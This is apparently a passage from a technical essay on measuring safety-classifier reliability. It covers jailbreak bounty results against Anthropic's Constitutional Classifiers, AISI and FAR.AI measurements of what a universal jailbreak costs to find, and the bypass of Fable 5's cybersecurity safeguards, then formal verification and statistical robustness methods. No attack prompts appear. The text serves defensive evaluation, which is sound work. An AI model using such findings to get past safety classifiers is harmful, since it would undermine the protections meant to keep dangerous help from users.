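| One classifier that reads both sides of the conversation | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

The attempts on the final version took an estimated 1,736 hours, and the one successful attack took 30.

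The apparent improvement in the last row depends on a single discovery. If vulnerabilities in the final version turned up independently and at the same rate as in the oldest, 198,000 attempts would still produce one or none about 12% of the time. For the last two systems, Anthropic also raised the maximum reward, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with marking guides. These changes probably made the attackers more effective, so the later systems may be better than they appear in this comparison.

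### What a failed search supports

The zero-failure bound assumes independent random draws, and hours of attack don't fit that assumption. In the first test of Constitutional Classifiers, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak. Dividing three by 3,000 would give a limit of one success per 1,000 hours, but the hours aren't independent because attackers learn as they go. An hour spent by someone with a new idea is also very different from an hour spent repeating an old one.

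Anthropic then held a public demonstration with an updated version of the system, in which 339 people spent a total of about 3,700 hours. For the first five days nobody got through all eight questions. Four people did so in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. If success had been equally likely on each of the seven days, the chance of all four falling in the last two would have been about 0.7%. Participants needed time to work through the questions, and Anthropic announced cash prizes two days after the start, so the late successes are not surprising and the first five days were poor evidence about the last two.

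A failed search therefore shows only that people with certain skills, tools and incentives did not find a particular kind of failure in a certain amount of time. Changing any of these can change the result. Participants in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak of the two-stage version in 569,000 attempts, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme found some, using automated tools and substantial effort. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

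Hours are also an imprecise unit. Cunningham and colleagues estimated them from activity in the system's logs, which would miss time people spent thinking or working elsewhere. The 198,000 attempts on the final version average about 114 an hour, so many of them can't have involved much thought.

The effort an attack takes can still be useful for comparing systems. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. According to Computer Weekly, the time AISI's testers took to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

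For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models and calculated the cost of finding a method that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find one that worked in every area tested. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

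The $58 is an upper limit on the cost of breaking Grok 4.5, because FAR.AI found an attack at that price. The $14,000 is a lower limit only for someone using FAR.AI's tools, because another attacker might know a cheaper way. FAR.AI writes that the result is "not a certificate of safety". FAR.AI held back some attacks, and for some models, applying expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

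Even a correct estimate of what an attack costs to find doesn't limit the number of failures in use. A classifier with an ordinary error rate of one in a million makes about 1,000 errors in a billion messages. But an attack that costs $14,000 to find may cost almost nothing to repeat, and the person who found it can share it. The number of failures then depends on how many people use it before the developer notices and blocks it.

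Blocking a known attack also changes the classifier that the experts tested. In June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier after Amazon researchers found a way around Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the new classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. The 99% applies to one technique, and an opponent can switch to another. At the time, nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, but Anthropic wrote that making any model fully resistant was probably impossible.

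Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a later change in the other direction, in which Anthropic retrained the biology classifier to allow more harmless requests. It checked that the new version still generally flagged harmful content. A developer can use a few days of ordinary traffic to measure how such a change affects false alarms, but experts have to attack the new version to find out whether it is easier to defeat.

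## What formal verification proves about a classifier

Formal verification can prove that a program meets a specification on every input in a stated set. A failed attack leaves open whether a better method would succeed, but such a proof rules that out for the inputs in the set. The proof holds regardless of how often each input occurs or who sends it.

A proof needs a specification, which states exactly what counts as a correct output, and a mathematical model of the program. For a neural network, the model consists of the weights and the operations that use them. The proof has to cover every input in the set, including inputs that nobody has run. The bank's payment classifier met all three requirements. Its specification was a rule about payments above $10,000, its code was known to use a single limit, and two checks settled every other amount.

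### A network with two inputs

Suppose a small network takes two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1, and computes

ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁).

ReLU, a function common in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The classifier flags an input if the result is above 1.5, and an engineer wants to prove that it never flags anything. Testing a thousand random inputs without a flag would show only that it flags at most 0.30% of all inputs.

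The simplest approach is interval arithmetic, which computes the range of each quantity from the ranges of the quantities it depends on. Both *x*₁ − *x*₂ and *x*₂ − *x*₁ lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives a number between 0 and 1, and the sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because interval arithmetic ignores the relationship between the two terms. The sum could reach 2 only if *x*₁ were both larger and smaller than *x*₂ by 1, which is impossible.

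Splitting the problem into cases fixes this. If *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, the second term is zero and the first is at most 1. If *x*₂ is larger, the first term is zero and the second is at most 1. The output therefore never exceeds 1, and the classifier never flags anything.

Carrying limits forward through a network like this is known as bound propagation, and intervals are its crudest form. A better form uses straight lines. When *z* is between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is never more than (*z* + 1)/2. Applying this to both terms gives

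(*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 + (*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1)/2 = 1,

because the inputs cancel. Linear bounds therefore prove the claim without any splitting.

They are not always enough. Adding a third term, ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), leaves the true maximum at 1, but the methods now give different limits:

| Method | Upper limit on the output |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 3 |
| Linear bounds | 2 |
| Linear bounds, split on which input is larger | 1.5 |
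| Linear bounds, also split on whether the inputs add up to more than 1 | 1 |

Most leading verifiers, the programs that search for such proofs, combine the two ideas in a method called branch and bound. The verifier computes a limit and stops if it is low enough. Otherwise, it splits the problem and repeats the process on each part. It can split on whether a particular ReLU's input is positive, as above, or divide the input range into smaller boxes. In the original example, cutting the square of possible inputs into quarters lets interval arithmetic prove a limit of 1. But a small colour image has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each would produce 2^3,072 boxes, so verifiers usually split the input range only when there are few inputs.

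### Why exact verification is hard

Once a verifier has fixed whether each ReLU's input is positive, the network is a linear formula, and standard methods can find its maximum. But 60 undecided ReLUs give 2^60 combinations, or about 10^18. Good bounds rule out most of them early, though no known method does so quickly for every network.

The 2017 paper "Reluplex", which introduced an early verifier, proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A fast method that worked for every ReLU network would therefore also give a fast method for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and solving it means deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all.

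Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) is 1 if the condition "A or B or not C" fails and 0 if it holds. Adding up one such term for each condition gives a total of zero exactly when they all hold. To rule out inputs strictly between 0 and 1, the network also computes a second total by adding up ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(2*x* − 1) for each input *x*, which is zero only when *x* is 0 or 1. Proving that the two totals are never both zero would prove that the puzzle has no solution.

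This shows that verification is at least as hard as 3-SAT. A violation, once found, is easy to confirm, which is the other half of the result. Confirming that none exists can be much harder, because there may be no short proof.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, so it doesn't show that useful networks are impractical to verify. A benchmark in the 2026 verification competition contains 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. Four verifiers solved all of them.

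### The 2026 verification competition

The competition, VNN-COMP, is the main public comparison of neural network verifiers. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a verifier can answer that the property holds, give an input that violates it, or give up. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for thirteen verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 violations. These are some of its results:

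| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Time limit | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Ten rules about its advice | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifier (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | Same label throughout a box around a sentence's rewordings | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Small pixel changes keep the label | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
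| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Pixel changes of up to 1/255 keep the label | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to one or more pixels keep the label | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verification has clearly improved since researchers first applied it to the aircraft networks, when some problems took days and others never finished. But the largest network in the table is still more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters.

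A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner solved every VGG-16 problem but left 77 of the 200 transformer problems undecided, although VGG-16 is about 2,000 times larger. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow changes to only a single pixel. Transformers also use operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the transformer benchmark excludes problems that a basic method could easily prove.

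Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. When a verifier reports a violation, the competition organisers can check it by running the network on the input that the verifier found. They have no such test for a claim that a property holds, so they penalise such a claim only when another verifier finds a valid violation. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94 penalties for wrong or unsupported answers, and the winner received one.

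A benchmark without known violations can't be used to detect false proofs. The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while the winner reported 123. But the designers had removed the cases where they could find a violation, so a program that always answered "proved" would have scored as well as ACT. ACT's 200 proofs may be correct, but it received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

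It is safer for the verifier to output its proof so that a simpler program can check it. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker for the verifier Marabou. The VNN-COMP organisers would like to require checkable proofs eventually.

### Proofs and verifiers written by AI

The verifier that came second, Vibecheck, is an AI-written program that searches for proofs. Two researchers built it over two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Vibecheck solved 3,108 problems in the main track without a penalty.

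AI can also write the proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a team of AI agents wrote a complete proof of that theorem in a little under two weeks. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a small, trusted program checks every step. People who rely on such a proof don't have to trust the AI that wrote it, but they do have to know that it proves the right statement. In this case, a program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Lean's standard mathematical library.

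Researchers have begun to apply formal verification to machine learning. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) includes Lean versions, produced with help from language models, of two of its main theorems. The theorems describe how simplified models learn, not what a particular trained classifier does.

The size of a trained classifier is an obstacle to formal verification. Daggitt (2026) points out in a talk on verification that just writing a network down in a system like Lean may crash the system. Even small networks have tens of millions of parameters, and PyTorch, which researchers use to build many of them, has more than 3,500 types of operation. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for defining, running and analysing networks inside Lean. An outside verifier can do the heavy computation, and Lean then checks the result.

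### "Harmful" has no formal specification

Formal verification needs a specification, and better proof-writing doesn't supply one. Mangal, Nori and Orso observe in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* that people use neural networks exactly where they can't write down a logical definition of correctness and have only examples of inputs with the right outputs.

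In the running example, an engineer who wanted to prove that the classifier misses no harmful messages among the million would need to know which ones are harmful. Finding out would require checking every message by hand, which would show any misses without a proof.

The engineer could instead use a second program as the specification and prove that the classifier always agrees with it. The classifier would then share every mistake the second program makes.

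Verification can still use a partial specification, which covers some aspect of the classifier's behaviour. A common one is robustness, meaning that small changes to an input don't change its label. Robustness helps against opponents who reword their messages, but it doesn't guarantee that the original label was right, since a program that labels every message harmless is perfectly robust.

Specifications are easier to write for the aircraft networks because their inputs are physical quantities. An engineer can describe a class of situations by giving ranges for those quantities, and then state what advice is acceptable. Another VNN-COMP benchmark, on controllers, requires a safety property to hold everywhere in the controller's range of states. The networks in that benchmark have two to six inputs.

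### Proofs about the neighbourhoods of test points

Most of the image properties in the competition cover only small changes to particular test images. The proofs hold for every input within the allowed range of changes, but the test images are a sample.

One of the competition's benchmarks includes a CIFAR-10 image classifier trained to be robust. It labels 83.5% of 10,000 test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN also proved that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel would alter the correct label. The verifier ran out of time on another 6.6%. Each proof is certain if the verifier is correct. For other images of the same kind, the 66.0% is an estimate with a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points.

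The same combination would work for messages. Suppose a reviewer draws 1,000 messages at random and confirms that the classifier labels them all correctly. A verifier then proves that no rewording from a stated list of allowed changes would change any of the labels. By the zero-failure bound, with 95% confidence, at most 0.30% of messages from that source are wrongly labelled or have a label that such a rewording would change. This is stronger than an ordinary hand check because it also covers an opponent who rewords randomly drawn messages in the allowed ways, though not one who starts from an unusual message or rewords it in some other way. If the verifier timed out on 50 of the messages, the reviewer would have to count those as possible failures, and the limit would rise to about 6%.

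For text, even describing the neighbourhood is difficult. The safeNLP benchmark includes a classifier that recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, and another for medical queries. Its designers changed characters and words in each sentence and had a language model rephrase it. They used a separate network to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers, then drew the smallest box containing all the lists for one sentence. The verifier had to prove that the classifier gave the right label everywhere in the box.

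The winner found violations in 61% of these boxes. Some of the violations may not correspond to any sentence, since most points in a box are just lists of numbers. A rewording that the designers didn't generate may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The designers could have checked the rewordings they did generate by running the classifier on them. A proof also covers other rewordings that fall inside the box, but nobody knows how many of an opponent's rewordings would.

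### Differences between the model and the system in use

Most proofs about networks use exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004, so a program that flags totals above 0.3 would flag it, even though the exact sum is 0.3. George and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which researchers used rounding errors to break networks that verifiers had certified as robust.

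VNN-COMP has to allow for this in its scoring. If a verifier's claimed violation misses the required output by no more than 0.0001 when the organisers run it, the verifier still gets full points. But the organisers don't count such a result against a verifier that claims a proof. Two verifiers can therefore give opposite answers to the same problem and both get full points.

Some researchers verify the program code instead of an idealised network, so that the proof accounts for rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of code, each already known to be safe or unsafe, for testing verifiers that work this way.

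Other differences arise outside the arithmetic. Developers usually convert a network to another format before verifying it, and the conversion can change what the network does. George and colleagues list further sources of error, such as differences in how the system prepares its inputs or pads short ones. Suppose an engineer proves that a classifier always flags a certain phrase in texts of up to 500 tokens. If the service cuts every message to 400 tokens before classifying it, the phrase can go undetected later in a message, even though the proof about the network itself is still correct.

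TorchLean narrows the gap between the network that is verified and the network that runs by using one definition for both. Some gap remains because Lean has not checked the fast code for graphics processors. Bertolino and Strigini point out more generally that a mathematical proof is always about an abstract object, so it doesn't establish that a physical computer running the program will do what its users need.

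### Proving an average accuracy

A proof can also support an average-case claim. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower limits on the accuracy of small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each transformer reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. There are 64^4, or 16,777,216, possible inputs, and the correct output is defined exactly for every one.

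The researchers trained 151 of these models. For each type of proof, they wrote a procedure that computes a number from a model's weights, and proved that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. Running the procedure on a model completes the proof for that model. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the procedure needs.

| Method | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
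|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 1.4 × 10^14 | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 3.4 × 10^7 | 95.3% |
| Bound parts of the model separately, with a correction | 2.1 × 10^6 | 70.2% |
| The same without the correction | 2.1 × 10^6 | 34.9% |

The first method treats the model as a black box and gives its exact accuracy. The others rely on mechanistic interpretability, working out from a network's weights how it does its job. Gross and colleagues found that the models' attention to a number increases by a factor of about 3.4 with each step up in its size, and that the models then copy whatever they attend to.

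The second method uses the fact that attention produces weighted averages. For example, if the model is right on the relevant sequences that contain only 50, 30 and at most one of 10 and 20, it must also be right on the input 10, 50, 20, 30. This leaves at most about 64^3 combinations of numbers to consider. The bound is lower than the true accuracy because the proof counts the model as wrong on an input whenever it fails on any of the simpler sequences, even if it gets the input itself right.

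The shorter proofs avoid even those combinations by taking the worst case for each part of the model separately. This loses precision for the same reason that interval arithmetic gave 2 instead of 1 in the two-input network. Two parts may depend on the same number, but their worst cases can assume different values for it. The correction in the table reduces this loss by moving most of the shared number's effect into one part, which doubled the accuracy that could be proved.

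Simplifying the model weakens the accuracy bound further. The matrix that controls attention consists almost entirely of one simple pattern, and the rest looks like noise. If the proof replaces each of its component matrices with a simple approximation, the leftover errors are small. But without an explanation of why those errors don't build up in practice, the proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that larger networks will often have this problem, since there may be no short explanation of why the noise stays small.

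Among proofs of the same type, the bounds were tighter when the simplified description fit the model better, so the bound is also a test of how well the researchers understand the model. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) consider such proofs a promising way to judge explanations of neural networks.

Random sampling measures accuracy much better here. If the classifier gets one of 1,000 random inputs wrong, the exact method gives 95% confidence that its accuracy is at least 99.5%. The shorter proofs give weaker limits, but these limits don't depend on which inputs are drawn. They are still claims about the average case, so a proven accuracy of 95.3% allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers.

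### The probability that a program is perfect

Someone with a proof may still doubt the verifier, the specification or the match between what was verified and the system in use. Bertolino and Strigini deal with such doubts by assigning a probability to perfection, by which they mean meeting the users' actual requirements, not just a formal specification.

Let *c* be the probability that a program is perfect, and *θ* its failure rate on each use if it is not. The probability that it gets through *T* independent uses without failing is

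*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *θ*)^*T*.

The first term is the chance that the program can't fail, and the second is the chance that it can fail but doesn't. As *T* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero while the first stays the same, so the chance of never failing can't fall below *c*.

Their examples include the airliner system described earlier, with its 3.6 million flights, and a critical system in a million cars that each make 300 trips a year for ten years, or three billion trips. They calculated the chance of no failures for programs that are certainly imperfect. The table adds the chances for programs that are 90% likely to be perfect:

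| Failure rate if imperfect | Airliners, *c* = 0 | Airliners, *c* = 90% | Cars, *c* = 0 | Cars, *c* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 2.7% | 90.3% | About 0% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 million | 69.8% | 97.0% | About 0% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 million | 96.5% | 99.6% | About 0% | 90% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.6% | 99.96% | 5% | 90.5% |

For the cars, even a failure rate of one in a billion gives only a 5% chance of no failures, and nobody could establish a rate that low by ordinary testing. A 90% chance that the program is perfect gives at least a 90% chance of no failures. Over long periods of use, moderate confidence that a program is perfect can be more useful than strong evidence of a very low failure rate.

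The two kinds of evidence can also be combined. Suppose an engineer thinks a program is 90% likely to be perfect and would otherwise fail once in 1,000 uses on average. Before any testing, its chance of getting through 1,000 uses without a failure is 93.7%. If it then passes 1,000 random tests, the probability that it is perfect rises to 96.1% by Bayes' rule, because an imperfect program would pass them all 37% of the time. The chance of getting through the next 1,000 uses rises to 97.5%, compared with 37% if the program had no chance of being perfect.

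It is hard to justify a value for *c*. Bertolino and Strigini think that well-known commercial software has a negligible chance of being free of defects. They consider 90% or more plausible for a very simple, thoroughly checked program, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold. They say the same of a proof of a narrow claim, such as that a program never gets stuck in one particular way. The best support would be a record of how often similar proofs had missed defects, but in 1998 they found that people weren't collecting such statistics.

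Verification competitions provide a little evidence about how often verifiers give false proofs. In the safeNLP benchmark, α,β-CROWN found a valid violation in all 662 cases where the property was false, so it gave no false proofs. If those cases were a random sample of similar problems, the zero-failure bound would put its rate of false proofs on false properties at no more than about 0.45%. This result doesn't address possible errors in the specification or in the system around the network.

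For the classifier in the running example, *c* is zero, because it makes 2,000 mistakes in a million messages. An engineer could still claim perfection for a narrower task by proving that a few lines of code in front of the classifier block every message containing a web address from a fixed list. If the proof is 95% likely to hold for the system in use, there is at least a 95% chance that no listed address will get through, however many messages arrive. The proof doesn't limit how many other harmful messages the classifier misses, so the reviewer still has to estimate that number from a sample.

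## Methods that combine sampling with proof or with knowledge of the model

A proof covers every input in a set, but it needs a formal specification and a network that a verifier can handle. Random checks work on a classifier of any size but leave the unchecked inputs uncertain. Some intermediate methods add a proven fact about the classifier, so that one check covers many inputs. Others make a weaker claim than a full proof, that failures make up at most a small share of a region.

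### Checks that settle their surroundings

Suppose a classifier takes one number between 0 and 1, computes a score and flags the input if the score is above 0.5. An engineer has proved that the score never changes by more than twice the change in the input, which means it has a Lipschitz constant of 2. If the input 0.3 has a score of 0.1, the score can rise by at most 0.4 within 0.2 of that input, so the classifier flags nothing from 0.1 to 0.5. Five checks can cover the whole range. Every input is within 0.1 of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, so if those five inputs all score 0.3 or less, the classifier never flags anything.

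The number of checks grows very quickly with the number of inputs. With two inputs, the same spacing needs a grid of 25 points. A small greyscale image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and a grid that comes within 0.1 of every possible value of every pixel needs 5^784 points, or about 10^548.

Each check would settle more if labels stayed the same over longer distances, but they can't do so everywhere. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* that if the label never changed within some fixed distance of any input, the classifier would have to give every input the same label. This is because a series of small steps can lead from a flagged input to an unflagged one, and the label has to change at one of those steps. A check near the boundary between two labels therefore settles very little about the inputs around it.

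Smoothness also fits text poorly, because removing the word "not" can turn a reassurance into a threat, and a good classifier has to change its label when that happens.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any image classifier into a smoother one without access to its weights. The standard version, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. The smoothed classifier's label is the one that the original classifier gives most often to such copies.
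2. Use a small first batch of copies to guess the majority label. Then draw a fresh batch and count how many copies get that label. Using one batch for both steps would tend to overstate the agreement.
3. Use the Clopper-Pearson method to compute a lower limit, *p*, on the label's share among all possible noisy copies.
4. If *p* is above 50%, the smoothed label can't change within a distance of *R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*) from the image.

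Here Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations above the mean, that has a share *p* of the curve's area to its left. The formula works because moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Copies with a different label make up at most 1 − *p* of the cloud. In the worst case, they all lie beyond a flat boundary straight ahead of the moving image, Φ⁻¹(*p*) standard deviations from the cloud's centre. Even then, half the copies get a different label only when the centre reaches that boundary.

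If all of 100,000 copies agree and the tester accepts a 0.1% chance of error, *p* is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 99.993%, and the radius is about 3.8*σ*. With other samples it would be:

| Noisy copies | Copies that agree | Lower limit on the share | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 99.31% | 2.5*σ* |
| 100,000 | 60,000 | 59.5% | 0.24*σ* |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 98.9% | 2.3*σ* |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 99.993% | 3.8*σ* |
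| 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 99.99993% | 4.8*σ* |

The radius is a straight-line distance across all the pixels together. If *σ* is 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 3.8*σ* is about 0.95. An opponent could change one pixel by 0.95, or all 784 pixels by 0.034 each, without changing the smoothed label. More noise gives a larger radius for the same level of agreement, but it also makes the copies harder to recognise, which lowers agreement.

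This is a worst-case claim about every image within the radius, including those an opponent chooses, and it has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Distribution shift doesn't affect it, because the tester chooses the noise and knows its distribution exactly. But the claim is about the smoothed classifier. Anyone using it has to label many noisy copies of every input, and the vote has a small chance of giving the wrong majority.

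The certificate also guarantees only that the label is stable, not that it is correct. If the smoothed classifier passes a harmful image, the certificate proves that it also passes every image within the radius. A person still has to check the original image's label and assume that small changes don't alter the correct label.

### Testing whether failures are rare in a region

The noisy vote depends on the share of nearby inputs that get a different label, not on how close the nearest one is. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) call this share the adversarial density in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*. They describe two classifiers near the same image. The one whose nearest failure is further away is wrong on most of the surrounding region, so smoothing it gives the wrong label. The other fails closer to the image but is wrong on only a small part of the region,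 so smoothing it gives the right label.

Their tool, PROVERO, tests whether the density is below a threshold *θ*. It draws random points from the region, runs the classifier on them and answers yes or no. The tester also chooses a margin *η* and a chance of error *δ*. If the density is at most *θ*, the tool answers yes with probability at least 1 − *δ*. If the density is above *θ* + *η*, it answers no with at least that probability. If the density is between *θ* and *θ* + *η*, it may give either answer.

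Estimating the density to within 0.1 percentage points, with a 1% chance of error, would take more than 55 million samples with a standard formula. PROVERO saves samples by trying easier questions first, such as whether the density is far above the threshold. If the threshold is 10% and the true density is 30%, it needs 4,246 samples.

Baluta and colleagues tested PROVERO on 38 image networks. On the five large networks that classify photographs, PROVERO finished within 2,000 seconds per image, while the formal verifier ERAN ran out of time on all five. PROVERO failed to give a clear answer in fewer than 5% of cases. With a threshold and margin of 0.1% each, it used around 660,000 samples per image on the network VGG16. This is more than necessary, because PROVERO relies on general-purpose bounds. By the exact binomial calculation, a single batch of about 32,000 samples would distinguish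 a density of 0.1% from one of 0.2% with the same 1% chance of error.

At these settings, a yes from PROVERO means, with 99% confidence, that at most 0.2% of the region gets a different label. This gives little protection against an opponent. For example, suppose a classifier's score adds up 784 pixels, some with a plus sign and some with a minus. Each pixel can change by a small fixed amount, and the label flips if the score moves by half the largest amount possible. An opponent who knows the signs can flip the label by moving every pixel in the right direction. Random changes mostly cancel out, and by Hoeffding's inequality they flip the label with a probability below 10⁻⁴², so PROVERO would correctly answer yes at any practical threshold.

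The density can still help to compare classifiers. For each image, Baluta and colleagues found the largest region in which PROVERO certified a density below about 0.1%, and compared its size with the smallest change that an attack program needed to flip the label. The average correlation was 0.86 for one attack and 0.84 for another. The two sizes can be strongly correlated even when one is much larger. In the example of the added pixels, both are proportional to the score's distance from the threshold, but the region has to be about 16 times the size of the smallest change that flips the label before random changes flip it 0.1% of the time.

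### Mapping the safe part of a region

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) presents ε-ProVe, a tool for finding where a network's failures are as well as how common they are. The tool starts with a box of possible inputs and a safety property, such as a robot not driving towards an obstacle. It runs the network on 3,500 random points in the box, then labels the box safe if all of them satisfy the property, or unsafe if all of them violate it. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and tests each part, stopping when the boxes get too small.

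The tool applies the zero-failure bound to each box in turn. If more than 0.5% of a box is unsafe, the probability that 3,500 random points all miss the unsafe part is below 0.995^3,500, or about one in 42 million. Across 40,000 boxes, the chance that the tool passes at least one such box is below 0.1%.

| Network | Inputs | Boxes labelled safe | Share of the region they cover | Share that is safe | Time |
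|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 2 | 335 | 78.5% | 79.1% (exact) | 0.4 seconds |
| Another small test network | 2 | 251 | 43.7% | 44.5% (exact) | 0.3 seconds |
| Robot navigation | 22 | 545 | 64.7% | 67.6% (estimate) | 61 seconds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 2,462 | 97.5% | 99.3% (estimate) | 27 seconds |

Each exact calculation took more than three hours, and the estimates came from a million random points. In two further tests, ε-ProVe labelled the whole region safe, and a formal verifier confirmed that neither region contained violations. Without the verifier, up to 0.5% of each region could still have been unsafe.

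In the aircraft example, only about 0.75% of the region is unsafe, so the 0.5% allowance within the "safe" boxes could include roughly two-thirds of all the unsafe inputs. The 0.5% is a share of each box's volume, so if real situations cluster in the unsafe part, the failure rate in use will be much higher than 0.5%.

*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that samples from a stated input distribution. The user specifies a set of acceptable outputs and how often the network's output must fall in it. The tool computes how many samples the test needs and, if the network fails, how much larger the acceptable set would have to be for it to pass.

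One test added noise to an image of a 7 and required the network to recognise at least 99% of the noisy versions, with a 0.1% chance of error. SAVER's first method comes from scenario optimisation, in which a solution has to satisfy a constraint in every sampled case. It needs

*N* ≥ (1/Δ) × (*e*/(*e* − 1)) × (ln(1/*β*) + 1)

samples, where Δ is the allowed failure rate and *β* is the chance of error. This gives 1,251. The second method estimates the whole distribution of outputs to within one percentage point, which takes 38,005 samples. The network failed by both methods. For the yes-or-no question, the zero-failure bound would have needed only 688 samples.

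In another test, the tool simulated an aircraft that steers along a runway using a noisy camera. The aircraft was required to be within 1 metre of the centre line after 100 metres in at least 90% of runs, and it failed. The scenario method, with 126 samples, widened the limit to 2.25 metres, and the other method, with 381 samples, widened it to 1.9 metres. The 1.9-metre limit has a weaker guarantee. It covered 90% of the simulated runs, but the method allows an error of ten percentage points, so the guarantee covers only 80% of future runs.

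### Robustness across a whole distribution

The method of Blohm and colleagues covers a whole input distribution instead of the surroundings of one image. It draws random images and records two numbers for each, the network's confidence in its label and the distance to the nearest image with a different label. An attack program or a formal verifier estimates the distance. The aim is a statement such as "fewer than 1% of the images that the network labels with at least 90% confidence have an image with a different label within a distance of 0.02".

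The tester usually won't know which confidence level and distance to use before seeing the sample. Choosing them afterward would invalidate an ordinary bound, just as picking the best of several prompts does. Blohm and colleagues solve this with an epsilon-net, a sample that contains at least one point from every region of probability at least *ε* in a chosen family. Here, each region is the set of images with at least a given confidence and less than a given distance. If the sample is an epsilon-net and contains no image from one of these regions, that region's probability is below *ε*, even if the tester chose the region after seeing the sample.

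The regions depend on only two numbers per image, so the required sample size doesn't depend on the number of pixels or the size of the network. For *ε* = 0.01% and a 1% chance of error, the required sample is 989,534 images. If at least 1% of images reach the chosen confidence level, the share of those that are not robust is then below 0.01%/1%, or 1%. The sample has to be this large mostly because the region can be chosen after sampling. For a region chosen in advance, about 46,000 clean checks would be enough to show that its probability is below 0.01%.

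Blohm and colleagues used 31,635 images and accepted a limit of 5% when they measured the distances with a slower verifier. They ran 230 tests on 40 networks with up to 9.5 million parameters and compared the guarantees with separate test images. The results were consistent with the guarantees in 78 of the 80 tests that used the verifier and 133 of the 150 that used the attack program.

Some of the 19 inconsistent runs may be due to the way the researchers made their samples. They added noise to a limited set of images, which is not quite the same as drawing new ones. Their own theorem shows how sensitive the guarantee is to this. If the probability of any event can differ by up to Λ between the two distributions, the 1% limit becomes

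(0.01% + Λ)/(1% − Λ).

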